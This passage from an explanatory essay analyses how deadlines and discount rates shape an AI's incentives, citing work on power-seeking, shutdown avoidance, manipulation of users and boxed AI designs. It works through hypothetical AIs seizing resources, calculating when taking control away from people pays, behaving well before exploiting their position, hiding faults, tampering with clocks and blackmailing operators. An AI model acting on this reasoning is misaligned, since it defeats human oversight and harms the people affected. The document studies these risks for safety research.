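Bennett and colleagues note that their argument also covers projects that arrange matter, such as galaxy-sized works of art. For paperclips, the limit depends on what the AI counts. If it counts the paperclips that exist at the end, the main limit is matter, and a tonne of steel makes no more paperclips in a colder universe. If it counts every paperclip it ever makes, including those it melts and remakes, the limit is usable energy. Waiting for a colder universe might then raise the total, but only after the AI has seized and exhausted everything within reach.

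Under either rule, the AI has a strong reason to build its collectors and probes quickly, but little reason to hurry with paperclips. If it followed Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, it would have taken apart most of Mercury by year 30 and might not have made a single paperclip. Once the probes had left, it could turn the rest of the solar system into paperclips at once or leave it alone for a billion years, with little effect on the final total. It could even let the stars keep burning, since Sandberg and colleagues calculate that a typical star loses only about 0.07 percent of its mass by shining. A risk of accidents or theft would be a reason to make the paperclips sooner, if finished paperclips were safer than raw material or still counted after being destroyed.

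The popular picture, in which the world quickly fills with paperclips, therefore fits an AI with a fairly near deadline or a steep discount better than one with an unbounded objective. Bostrom's 2003 version, in which factories take the place of paperclips, is closer to what an unbounded objective implies. A delay in making paperclips would not necessarily make people any safer. Solar collectors surrounding the sun at Mercury's distance would cut off most of the earth's sunlight within about three decades, even if the AI had no immediate use for the earth.

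## How the horizon changes the incentive to gain power and avoid shutdown

An AI can have a reason to strip a place of its resources even if its objective gives no weight to what happens there. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) worked out when an AI has such a reason. They model an AI with an end-state objective in a universe divided into regions. The AI's actions in each region may use up or produce resources, and it can use what it gains in one region for work in another.

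They call a series of actions a *cheap lunch* if it eventually replaces all the resources it uses and produces extra, as solar panels do once they have generated more energy than it took to make them. If the AI is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there would provide the resources for a better result elsewhere than the AI could otherwise get, then every best plan takes resources from that region. The same is true if the AI cares about the region a little, as long as the improvement elsewhere is larger than any difference the region's condition could make to the score.

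Their example is a universe of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burnt. The AI scores points for bits set to 1. At each step, it can burn one bit in each region to gain a unit of energy, and it can spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. If people live in a region that the AI gives no weight, and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all of their bits or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it sets as many bits there to 1 as it can and burns nearly all the rest, which the residents are unlikely to want either.

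The proof assumes the AI can add steps to its plan whenever that would raise the score. The plan has a final state but no fixed end date. With a deadline ten steps away, the AI could burn at most ten bits in any region, so a region of 1,000 bits would keep at least 990. A deadline also rules out any plan that would gain more resources than it uses but takes too long to do so. Solar panels that need three years to generate the energy used to make them are no use to an AI with two years left.

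A short deadline doesn't protect everything. An AI in a great hurry would have more reason to burn a forest for energy than to cover it with solar panels. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives roughly $10^7$ joules of sunlight a day and holds roughly $10^8$ joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter, so burning that matter yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight.

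Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that a sufficiently powerful AI of this kind would trade with people only as long as trade gained it more than force would. They assume the AI knows the consequences of all its actions. They also model it as separate from the world it acts on, so their model can represent someone switching it off only crudely.

### How patience changes which option is more powerful

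Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a position, they give every state a random reward and work out the best total the AI could get from there. They then average this over all the possible rewards:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[V^*(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

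$V^*$ is the highest discounted total reward the AI can get from state $s$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average. The definition subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current state, because the AI can no longer change it. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, an AI stuck in one state forever has a power of 1/2, the average of one reward. An AI that can choose which of two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two rewards.

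Suppose an AI has to choose between two doors. The left door leads to a hall with two rooms. The AI can spend one step in whichever room it prefers, but both rooms then lead to the same cellar, where it stays for ever. The right door leads to a hall with a single corridor. The AI has to spend one step in the corridor, and can then choose between two rooms in which to stay for ever. The left hall offers a choice now and none later, and the right hall offers the reverse:

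$$\text{Power}_{\text{left}} = (1-\gamma)\tfrac{2}{3} + \gamma\,\tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{Power}_{\text{right}} = (1-\gamma)\tfrac{1}{2} + \gamma\,\tfrac{2}{3}$$

| Discount factor per step | Power of the left hall | Power of the right hall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.66 |

The left hall is more powerful if the discount factor is below 0.5, and the right hall is if it is above. Deadlines produce the same reversal. If the AI adds up undiscounted rewards, the left hall is better on average over one step after the hall, the two are equal over two steps, and the right hall is better over three or more. With an end-state objective, the right hall is better as soon as the final date is two steps away, because the room the AI chooses in the first step then doesn't count.

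If the two halls themselves earn the same reward, a very patient AI with a random goal goes right about two times in three, and a very impatient one goes left about two times in three. So the AI is more likely to choose the door that gives it more power, but many goals still favour the other door.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) gives a similar graph and proves two general results, one for a discount factor of 0 and one for a discount factor of 1. When the discount factor is 0 and every action has a predictable result, the most powerful move is to the position with the most possible next states. When it is 1 and the AI can stay put, no move is more powerful than doing so, because the AI can still make any other move later and delay does not reduce the value of later rewards.

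Turner also shows that AIs don't always tend to choose the option that gives them more power. In one of his examples, high rewards are more common than low ones and the discount factor is 0.12. For about 91 percent of random goals, the best choice is then to go through whichever of two states gives the AI less power.

In these models, shutdown is a state that the AI can never leave. Suppose an AI that doesn't discount the future can end up either shut down or in one of nine other permanent states. If its goal is random, shutdown is the best of the ten only one time in ten. According to *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, the results about reaching many final states apply when the AI doesn't discount. An AI with a discount factor near 0 compares only the states it can reach in the next step. If these are shutdown and one other state, a random goal is equally likely to favour either.

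Some of Turner and colleagues' results hold for every discount factor. If one action leads to a copy of everything that another action leads to, plus more, then at least as many goals favour the first. A short horizon can eliminate that advantage but can't reverse it.

### What removing the off switch is worth

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when an AI with a particular objective would gain by taking control away from people. The AI earns a reward of $r$ at each step while it is running. People shut it down with probability $p$ at each step, after which it earns nothing. The AI can instead take over, which always succeeds and removes the risk of shutdown for good. This costs it $C$, as well as the reward for the step in which it happens. The gain from taking over at once is

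$$\Delta = \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma} - C - \frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

The first term is the value of running for ever from the next step onwards, and the last is the value of leaving people in control. Suppose each step is a year, with a 1 percent chance of shutdown. At a 2 percent annual discount rate, taking over is worth $50r$ before subtracting the cost $C$, and leaving people in control is worth $34r$, so the gain is $16r - C$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the AI would lose $0.98r$ by taking over even if $C$ were zero, because the reward it gives up this year is worth more than the extra safety from shutdown later.

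For an AI with a deadline $T$ years away and no discount, the gain becomes

$$\Delta_T = (T-1)\,r - C - \frac{1-(1-p)^T}{p}\,r$$

| Objective | Leaving people in control | Taking over | Gain before $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount factor of 0.5 | $1.98r$ | $1.00r$ | $-0.98r$ |
| 10-year deadline | $9.56r$ | $9r$ | $-0.56r$ |
| 50-year deadline | $39.5r$ | $49r$ | $9.5r$ |
| 2 percent discount | $34r$ | $50r$ | $16r$ |
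| No deadline or discount | $100r$ | infinite | infinite |

A takeover that forfeits only the first year's reward benefits the AI if the deadline is at least 15 years away. If a takeover is worthwhile at all, the AI does best to act immediately. An AI with a 50-year deadline that has left people in control for 36 years has only 14 years left, so it would no longer gain from a takeover. In this model, the incentive fades as the deadline approaches, though an AI that is about to miss a target may become more willing to gamble.

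For discounting AIs, Saklakov also works out the discount factor at which a takeover with $C = 0$ breaks even. His formula simplifies to $1/(1+\sqrt{p})$, where $p$ is the risk of shutdown per step, so the AI gains from a takeover whenever its discount rate per step is below $\sqrt{p}$. If each step is a year and the risk of shutdown is 1 percent, the AI gains at any discount rate below 10 percent. At a discount rate of 2 percent, it gains if the yearly risk is above 0.04 percent, or 1 in 2,500.

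All these thresholds depend on how long a takeover interrupts the AI's work. If the interruption lasted a day instead of a year, an AI with a 10-year deadline would gain about $0.5r$ by taking over, and the break-even deadline would fall from 15 years to about nine months. Even an AI with a discount factor of 0.5 a year would gain about a week's reward. A short horizon reduces the benefit of a takeover, but it removes the incentive only if the AI would lose more by taking over than it would gain afterwards.

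An end-state objective offers less protection, because it doesn't count the reward lost during a takeover. Suppose an AI scores $F$ if it is still running on a date ten years away, and nothing otherwise. If it leaves people in control, it has a 90 percent chance of lasting until then, so removing the risk is worth about 10 percent of $F$, less $C$. As Byrnes's argument implies, a bonus for human control on the final date wouldn't help much.

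Growth increases the incentive to avoid shutdown. With a 50-year deadline, the original factory makes all its paperclips in about the last ten years, so a shutdown before then means no paperclips. If shutting down the AI also stops the factory, a 1 percent yearly risk of shutdown lowers the best average total from 546 to about 348. An AI that gave up its first year of building to remove the risk would make 494.

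### Takeovers that fail and factories that keep running

Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds. If it instead succeeds with probability $q$, and people shut the AI down for good when it fails, then the value of running without the risk of shutdown must be multiplied by $q$. With a 2 percent discount, a takeover with no other drawback is worthwhile only if $q$ is above 68 percent. A 0.1 percent discount lowers that threshold to 9 percent. With a 50-year deadline, $q$ must be above 81 percent, and with a 10-year deadline and one-year steps, even certain success is not enough. Under an unbounded objective, any chance above zero is enough, because the AI would be risking $100r$ for a chance at an infinite total.

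An AI that is unsure a takeover would succeed can also have a reason to wait. Saklakov notes that the analysis is more complicated if the AI's chances improve over time. With a 2 percent discount, an AI with a 90 percent chance of success today would do better to wait a year if its chance would then be 91 percent, because it would keep earning rewards in the meantime. Years of cooperation would therefore be weak evidence that an AI had nothing to gain from a takeover.

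Another assumption is that the AI gets no more reward once people shut it down. This is false for a paperclip maximiser whose factory can run without the AI. If the owners kept the factory running at half its output after a shutdown, the gain from a takeover at a 2 percent discount would fall from $16r$ to $7.5r$. If they kept it running at full output, the takeover would only waste a year. So a designer could weaken the incentive by making sure the work continues without the AI, though this would fail if the AI expected its owners to stop making paperclips.

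The probability of shutdown may not stay fixed either. Saklakov argues that if people know an AI would gain by taking over, or at least lose nothing, they have a reason to shut it down first. If the AI expects this, its incentive to take over grows. At a 2 percent discount rate, raising the yearly risk of shutdown from 1 to 5 percent increases the gain from $16r$ to $35r$. Saklakov concludes that peace is stable only if the AI would lose by taking over. The argument assumes that each side knows the other's incentives, but people would find it hard to learn the incentives of an AI that was hiding them.

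### Influencing people

An AI may be able to lower the risk of shutdown by persuading people to trust it. At a 2 percent discount, cutting the yearly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent is worth $6.8r$. With a 10-year deadline, it is worth about $0.2r$, or 11 weeks' reward. That is much less, but the AI might give up almost no reward by persuading people, so it could still have a reason to do it.

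*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies AI systems that can change the preferences of the people who judge them. Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether a shorter horizon makes such influence less likely. The paper reconciles their views by identifying three effects of the horizon, which can oppose one another.

The simplest reason the horizon matters is that some kinds of influence take time. If changing someone's mind takes at least 20 steps, a system that looks only 10 steps ahead in training cannot complete the plan within those 10 steps. A longer horizon makes slower plans possible and still allows all the quicker ones.

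A longer horizon also gives a system more time to benefit from influencing people. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who dislikes them at first. The first recommendation loses the system 100 points, but it turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one gains 100. The system's total is zero after two steps and positive from the third.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases in which a person has only two possible sets of preferences and can't change back. If the average reward per step is higher after the person's preferences change than the best the system could get without changing them, then with a long enough horizon, every optimal plan includes changing them. Any early loss of reward is fixed, so it becomes negligible when averaged over enough steps.

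Third, a longer horizon can include delayed harms that a shorter one leaves out. Clickbait gets more attention today but makes users trust the recommendations less tomorrow. A system with a horizon of one step chooses clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Shortening the horizon would therefore protect Bob from the conspiracy theories but expose him to clickbait. An AI that hides a fault from its owners to avoid being switched off this week is like the clickbait system. If it also counted next year's results, it would have to consider how the owners might react when they found out. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people, and that a very short one may make the system much less useful.

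### Philosophical challenges

Saklakov starts from a particular objective, but many arguments about power-seeking are meant to apply to AIs whose goals are unknown. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) examines how much these arguments can show. He models an AI moving through a decision tree, a diagram of branching choices and chance events that end in outcomes. The AI has more power in one position than in another if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes.

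An AI with a random goal is more likely to choose one position over another if the first offers everything the second does and more. If the first extends the range of options in every direction, as extra money or energy might, the AI is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney thinks there is some truth in applying this to survival too, since an AI that stays running can usually still choose to do nothing.

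Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and then there may be no fact about which option gives more power. Tarsney proves this with an example that works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, the first option lets the AI rule out one of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An AI that objects to only one outcome prefers the first option, because it is certain to avoid that outcome instead of having a 5/6 chance of avoiding it. An AI that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a 1/2 chance of getting that outcome instead of 1/3. Without some knowledge of the AI's goals, an observer can't say which option it is more likely to choose.

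Tarsney concludes that power is a common instrumental goal in a limited sense. He expects this claim to be most useful for predicting the behaviour of AIs with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, since that much power would serve almost any goal. It may predict little about AIs that compete with many other agents, since pursuing power is then risky and means giving up other things.

Facts about an AI's goals, such as its horizon, could settle cases Tarsney leaves open. He treats every way of scoring the outcomes as possible, but an AI with a one-week horizon is indifferent between outcomes that differ only after that week. If near-absolute power would take ten years to acquire and bring no benefits along the way, that AI has no reason to pursue it.

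Thorstad (2026) is more sceptical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He separates three claims: that power would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would probably pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Only the third supports fears of catastrophe, and he argues that it doesn't follow from the first two. For example, money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

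Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues. The first is that the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which is not the same as taking over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that an AI would tend to gather resources at others' expense, and only for discount factors close to 1. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that disempowering people might reduce an AI's options, for example by leaving it with fewer agents to interact with.

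Second, the results depend on how the modeller divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, that the AI can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that most goals favour going there, at any discount rate. If a sensible AI would instead see all of Dreamland's states as much the same, then the number of states tells us little about what the AI will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

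Thirdly, even if most possible goals favour avoiding shutdown, most of the goals an AI is likely to have may not. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, yet most people wouldn't harm her. Thorstad argues that training could similarly make some goals far more probable than others. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer faster, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. That is evidence that the model recognises the problem, but much weaker evidence of how an AI would behave if it had a long-term objective and a real opportunity to gain power.

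The second and third objections seem right about arguments that count possible goals, but they don't affect the calculation for an AI known to have a particular objective, such as a paperclip maximiser. If such an AI also had scruples like Thorstad's, they would be part of $C$ in Saklakov's formula, and the horizon would determine how strong they had to be to prevent a takeover. With a 1 percent yearly risk of shutdown and one-year steps, the AI's reluctance to take over would have to outweigh 9.5 years' reward under a 50-year deadline, 16 years' at a 2 percent discount and 909 years' at a 0.1 percent discount. Under an unbounded objective, no finite reluctance would be enough, so only a rule that the AI would not break for any reward could stop it.

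## What a deadline prevents and what it does not

A designer who can't give an AI reliable scruples can still give it a deadline, so that it gains nothing from a takeover that would take longer. The AI might even report other AIs that were planning a takeover, if doing so raised its score before the deadline.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith compares an AI that maximises paperclips across all of time and space with one that has to make between three and five paperclips before 5 pm today. The second AI can get more than 99 percent of the available score without doing anything destructive, so a takeover could add less than 1 percent, and would have to do so before 5 pm. Carlsmith thinks this is most reassuring if the AI isn't arbitrarily powerful.

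His earlier report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), adds that a long horizon can justify early sacrifices. An AI that looks years ahead might spend months behaving well so that people will deploy it, then exploit its position. An AI with a short horizon has less time to make up for those months, and is also more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

A contributor to an AI safety forum proposed that, as a general rule, AIs should run for a fixed time and then shut off. In the proposer's example, the AI maximises the money in a bank account for one day, then maximises the probability of shutting itself off. It might do a lot of damage in a day, but the proposer thought it would have little reason to make itself more capable or to resist shutdown.

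A commenter pointed out that this AI doesn't have a short horizon, because its objective changes at the deadline. An AI whose goal is to be off might make sure that nobody can ever turn it back on, and ending the world would be a reliable way to do that. The proposer replied that the AI was only meant to stop counting money after the first day. That is a true deadline, but an AI with nothing left to gain has no reason to switch itself off, so someone else has to do it.

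### Limiting the quantity alone

A designer could limit the number of paperclips instead of the time, but in *Superintelligence* Bostrom argues that the AI may never be certain that it has reached its target. He imagines an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips. It can always give some probability to having miscounted them or to having false memories of making them, so it may always expect to score higher by continuing than by stopping.

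Suppose the AI scores 1 if it has made exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise. After its first count, it puts the chance of a mistake at one in a million, and each recount cuts that chance to a tenth. The tenth recount then raises its average score by only about $9 \times 10^{-16}$, but nothing else the AI could do would raise it at all, so it recounts. When recounting stops helping, it can build better instruments, or more computers to work out whether its memories are real.

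People don't check endlessly, partly because it would take time away from their other goals. But giving an AI several limited goals may not stop it from doing so. A 2026 forum essay describes an AI that wants an Armani suit, a Prada bag and a Rolex watch. Once it has all three, it could still use up the earth's resources checking that none is fake.

### Limiting quantity and time together

The essay proposes limiting time as well as quantity, but it warns that some ways of mentioning time don't work. In an example from the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, an AI's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Gallow argues that the AI has no reason to hoard resources or develop new technology first, because that would delay the milk. According to the essay, the AI would fetch the milk but might then convert the earth into computers to confirm the delivery.

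The reply is correct if late milk has any value. Suppose the value of the milk halves every ten minutes. If the AI discovers a day later that it delivered cream by mistake, correcting the error is worth about $2^{-144}$ of the original value. That is still more than zero, so the AI has a reason to keep looking for errors. "As soon as possible" therefore works like a discount, not a deadline. If the instruction is to deliver the milk within ten minutes, correcting an error found in the eleventh minute is worth nothing.

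The essay also defends a quota that repeats, such as exactly ten million paperclips every year. Taking over the earth to check this year's count might cause a geological disaster or provoke people into fighting back, which could interfere with next year's quota. Suppose the AI scores a point for each of the next 50 years in which it meets the quota, and after thousands of recounts the chance of an error this year is one in a billion. Perfect checking would then gain it a billionth of a point. If trying to take over the earth had even a one-in-a-thousand chance of ending production for good, the AI would lose about 0.05 points on average, 50 million times what it would gain.

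This argument works only because the AI cares about later years, which also gives it a reason to stop people from switching it off. With a 50-year deadline and a 1 percent yearly risk of shutdown, removing that risk was worth 9.5 years' reward in the earlier calculation, and the same applies to quotas. The essay misses this because it considers a takeover only as a way of checking the count. If the objective reset each January and gave no weight to later years, the AI would have much less reason to avoid shutdown. But it would also lose the essay's reason for restraint, since provoking people in December wouldn't reduce that year's reward if they couldn't respond until January.

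| Instruction | How long checking can raise the score | Reason to stay in operation |
|---|---|---|
| Make exactly a million paperclips | For ever | To go on checking |
| Deliver milk as soon as possible | For ever | To go on checking |
| Deliver milk within ten minutes | Ten minutes | None after ten minutes |
| Make exactly ten million paperclips every year | Until the end of each year | To meet later quotas |

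A single task with a limited quantity and a fixed end is the safest of the four. Even then, the AI has a reason to do anything within the ten minutes that makes success slightly more likely, such as taking the neighbours' milk as well.

### Harm after the deadline

Yudkowsky met would-be AI designers whose mathematics didn't work for an infinite future, so they proposed a planning horizon of a thousand years instead. He objected that such an AI would be willing to take an action that made the galaxy explode, as long as the explosion came at least 1,001 years later. The AI wouldn't seek out the explosion, because it would gain nothing from it. But if a power source for its factory had this side effect and saved even one paperclip compared with the alternatives, the AI would use it.

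Shortening the deadline gives the AI less time to do damage, but it also means the AI ignores more of the damage that comes later. A commenter on the forum proposal imagined starting with an AI that shares people's values and has an endless horizon, then gradually shortening the horizon. At first the results get worse, because the AI uses up resources for quick gains. Eventually it becomes so short-sighted that it can't do much harm and is fairly easy to control. The turning point depends on the AI's abilities, and the commenter thought that even a horizon of seconds could be risky for a very capable AI.

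The AI can also build things that outlast its deadline. An AI with one day to earn money might write trading programs that run without it. If adding an off switch took a second that it could have spent trading, it would leave the switch out. A program written in such a hurry may have no deadline. The proposer argued that hidden copies of the AI would have no reason to pursue rewards after the deadline, which is true of exact copies but may not be true of these programs.

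People who found a one-day AI useful would probably run a new one every morning. Another commenter suggested that these AIs might cooperate, each setting up profitable trades for the next. Critics answered that today's AI gets no score for tomorrow's profits, and that tomorrow's AI cannot reward it.

The suggestion is more convincing as a point about selection. Suppose the designers test several types of AI for 100 days each and keep the type with the highest average daily profit. A type that leaves good trades for its successors could win, even though the designers measured profit only one day at a time. If different types took turns with the same account, a type that used up everything it inherited would do better. So a series of short deadlines can favour long-term behaviour, depending on how the designers run the comparison.

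### Fast plans and unreliable clocks

A deadline rules out only the plans that would take longer than it allows, and a more capable AI can do more in the same time. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* therefore warns that a time limit short enough to be safe may not stay safe. Suppose a takeover would now take six months, and that this time halves every year. After about seven and a half years, a one-day deadline would no longer rule it out.

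The same report mentions that an AI might find a way to stop and start its internal clock. In the factory model, if the deadline is when a dial reads 50 years, an AI that can hold the dial still for ten years makes 1,484 paperclips instead of 546. If it can hold the dial still forever, it has no deadline. The forum proposer suggested taking the date from a consensus of satellites and deep-space probes, which would be harder to falsify. A commenter objected that any clock signal is only a stand-in for the date people have in mind, and that an AI trained to respond to the signal might not respond to the date.

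Bostrom's argument about the count also applies to the time, because even an accurate clock leaves some doubt. Suppose it is a minute past five, and the AI is 99.9999 percent sure that its 5 pm deadline has passed. If it has, nothing the AI does can affect its score, but if the clock is fast, a little more checking might still help. The AI should therefore act as though it were not yet five, because its actions matter only in that case. It can't be certain that the period has ended, even though the 2026 essay is right that by the end it has either met the objective or not.

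A small penalty for activity would help. If the AI lost a thousandth of a point for every hour it kept working, a one-in-a-million chance of gaining a point would not be worth an hour's work. The same penalty would stop Bostrom's AI from recounting for ever, even without a deadline. The AI might avoid the penalty by having another machine do the checking, so the designer would have to count that machine's hours too. People could also cut the power at 5 pm. The AI would lose almost nothing, so it would have very little reason to prevent this.

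### Short horizons and risky choices

An AI that expects to stop soon has less reason to protect whatever keeps it going. In *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) modelled an AI that must stop when it runs out of some resource. In one example, the resource is a user's satisfaction with an AI assistant. Each reply adds or subtracts points, and the user ends the conversation if the total falls to zero. The table shows the three possible replies when the user has 10 points of satisfaction left.

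| Reply | Possible changes | Average change | Average if the AI can lose at most 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Give a moderate answer | 90% +10, 10% −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Give an extremely detailed answer | 95% +10, 5% −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for the user, who bears the full loss of 100 if the extremely detailed answer goes wrong. But the AI can't lose more than the 10 points that remain, so if this is its last reply, it does best to give the extremely detailed answer.

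With a longer horizon, the AI has more to lose by ending the conversation early. Jarne Ornia and colleagues found that the AI stops choosing the risky answer once the horizon reaches some length between 100 and 200 rounds. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose satisfaction is at 1 point, and the AI wants to raise it to 21 so that it can survive a loss of 20. Asking 20 safe questions would do this, but would earn 1 point a round instead of about 7, a sacrifice of about 120 points. Two extremely detailed answers would do it in two rounds, with about a 10 percent chance of ending the conversation. If later rounds are worth 7 points each, the expected loss from that risk is about 70 points with 100 rounds left, which is less than the 120 points sacrificed by asking safe questions, and about 140 with 200 rounds left, which is more.

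Harsher penalties don't solve the problem, because an AI that can lose only 10 would act the same if the −100 became −1,000. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that a designer can instead reward a safer action enough to make it the best choice, provided that the safer and risky actions share no possible outcomes. Asking for more detail meets that condition, but in many real tasks no action would.

The paper's model assumes a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational AI. The paper also reports a test of five language models on a similar problem. Each model started with \$1 and, each round, chose between a silver coin that always paid \$1 and a golden coin that was equally likely to win or lose \$10. The game ended if the money ran out. With three rounds to play, starting with the golden coin gives a slightly higher average total, \$6.88 compared with \$6.50. With ten rounds,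 starting with the silver coin is better.

The three models that reasoned step by step (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose gold in the short game and silver in the long one. Two models without this ability chose silver in both games. The reasoning models also chose silver in the short game when prompted to answer quickly. The test was too small to show how common this pattern is, but the result fits the prediction that better planning can make an AI take more risks when its horizon is short.

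Giving an AI a fixed target as well as a deadline removes its reason to check endlessly, but can give it a reason to take extreme risks. Suppose an AI scores only if it has exactly a million paperclips by 5 pm, and its usual method will leave it ten short. It would get a higher average score from a method with a 5 percent chance of success and a 95 percent chance of burning down the factory. An AI that scored a point for every paperclip would keep to the usual method.

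### A sealed room

The deadline can be a physical event instead of a reading on an unreliable clock. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an AI called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. Its objective covers only the current *episode*, the stretch of activity over which it adds up its rewards. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

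The AI can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all the rewards that count. Power in the outside world is therefore useless to it, however capable it is.

The AI has to learn this from experience, though, and might instead come to believe that its reward is the number stored in the computer's memory, not the number the operator typed. It could then try to trick the operator into doing something outside that would later change that memory. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, the AI's experience fits both beliefs equally well.

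Cohen and colleagues address this by making the AI favour explanations of its experience that need little memory during an episode. An explanation that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens needs less memory than one in which outside events affect the current rewards, because the AI has to keep track only of the room. They prove that if the preference for low memory use is strong enough, the AI will almost certainly eventually settle on explanations that give it no reason to influence the outside world.

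The proof assumes that the true explanation of the AI's world is among those it considers. This makes BoMAI impossible to run in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many other possible ones. The proof also assumes that accurate explanations involving the outside world need more memory than the true one.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, looked for evidence on this in ten standard control tasks. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among the programs that scored above the median. Tasks with two or three variables needed networks 8 to 20 units wide, while the two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600. This supports the idea that larger environments take more memory to model. But the fourfold gap between the two 24-variable tasks suggests that other things matter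 too, and the study didn't compare any environment with and without its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

The guarantee covers only what happens eventually. For the period before that, there is an informal argument that the AI would learn that opening the door ends its rewards, and would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. A human mentor, who chooses the AI's actions in some early episodes, could teach it this.

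The room also doesn't make the AI's answers correct. BoMAI gets reward by convincing the operator, whether or not its answer is right. Cohen and colleagues suggest using later episodes to ask for the best argument against an earlier answer. Their 2021 paper describes a version in which two AIs in the room argue for opposite answers, and both lose if the door opens before the debate is over. Another version rewards the AI for text that helps the operator predict real events.

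They take more seriously the possibility of BoMAI blackmailing the operator by threatening to cause harm outside. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, because it doesn't care what happens there. They reply that the AI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. That seems right for an open threat, but it wouldn't protect an operator who believed a convincing answer and followed harmful advice. BoMAI has no reason to prefer harmful advice, but also none to avoid it if the operator would rate it highly. The room can enforce the deadline, but it doesn't make the AI care what happens afterwards.

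### What short deadlines cost

Deadlines reduce output most when a task's benefits come slowly. Suppose the factory's owners run ten AIs one after another, each maximising the paperclips made in its own five years. None of them builds a machine, because building one would not increase its total within five years. After 50 years they have made 50 paperclips, compared with 546 for a single AI with a 50-year deadline. If a machine can be melted into one paperclip, the first AI melts the only machine at the end of its five years, and the ten AIs make six paperclips in total.

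The owners can avoid this loss by doing the long-term planning themselves. They could tell each of the first eight AIs to maximise the number of machines at the end of its five years, and the last two to make paperclips. The factory would then make 546, although no AI planned more than five years ahead.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* accepts that AIs with short horizons can do parts of long tasks and draw up long-term plans for people to carry out. But it expects demand for AIs that pursue long-term goals directly, because people and institutions want to automate work such as running companies, managing scientific experiments and pursuing political aims. Competition could push them to hand over more and more of this work. The owners' ten-step plan works in the factory because they know the growth rate and nothing unexpected happens. In a business where conditions changed every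 week, a competitor whose AI could revise the whole plan might do much better.

A commenter on the forum proposal described the general method as giving a short-sighted AI a reward that approximates the long-term value of its actions. In the factory, this reward is the number of machines for the first 40 years. If the approximation were perfect, the AI would behave exactly like one with a long horizon, so the method would add no safety by itself. The commenter hoped that having people judge the actions would add safety, since people may trust their own judgement of an action more than an AI's forecast of its distant results. But people would then have to estimate the long-term value correctly. For example, if the factory's owners forgot to change the instruction in year 40, they would have 148 machines and no paperclips.

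## Whether trained AI systems adopt the horizon they are given

The factory's AI has exactly the objective its designers wrote down, but developers of modern AI systems have less control over the objective. They train a neural network by scoring its behaviour and adjusting its internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A discount factor or an episode length is part of the scoring procedure, so it affects which behaviour training reinforces. Training does not copy it into the network as a preference.

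Suppose a company trains an AI to run a paperclip factory in five-year episodes, and the machines used in training can make paperclips but can't build other machines. An AI that cares only about the next five years will make paperclips from the first day. So will an AI that cares about all future paperclips, and so will one that has merely picked up a habit of running machines. All three get the same score, so the company can't tell from the scores which one it has trained. If the company then moves the AI to a factory where machines can build more machines, the five-year AI will go on making paperclips, but the AI that cares about all future paperclips will start building machines.

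### What agents learn from a time limit

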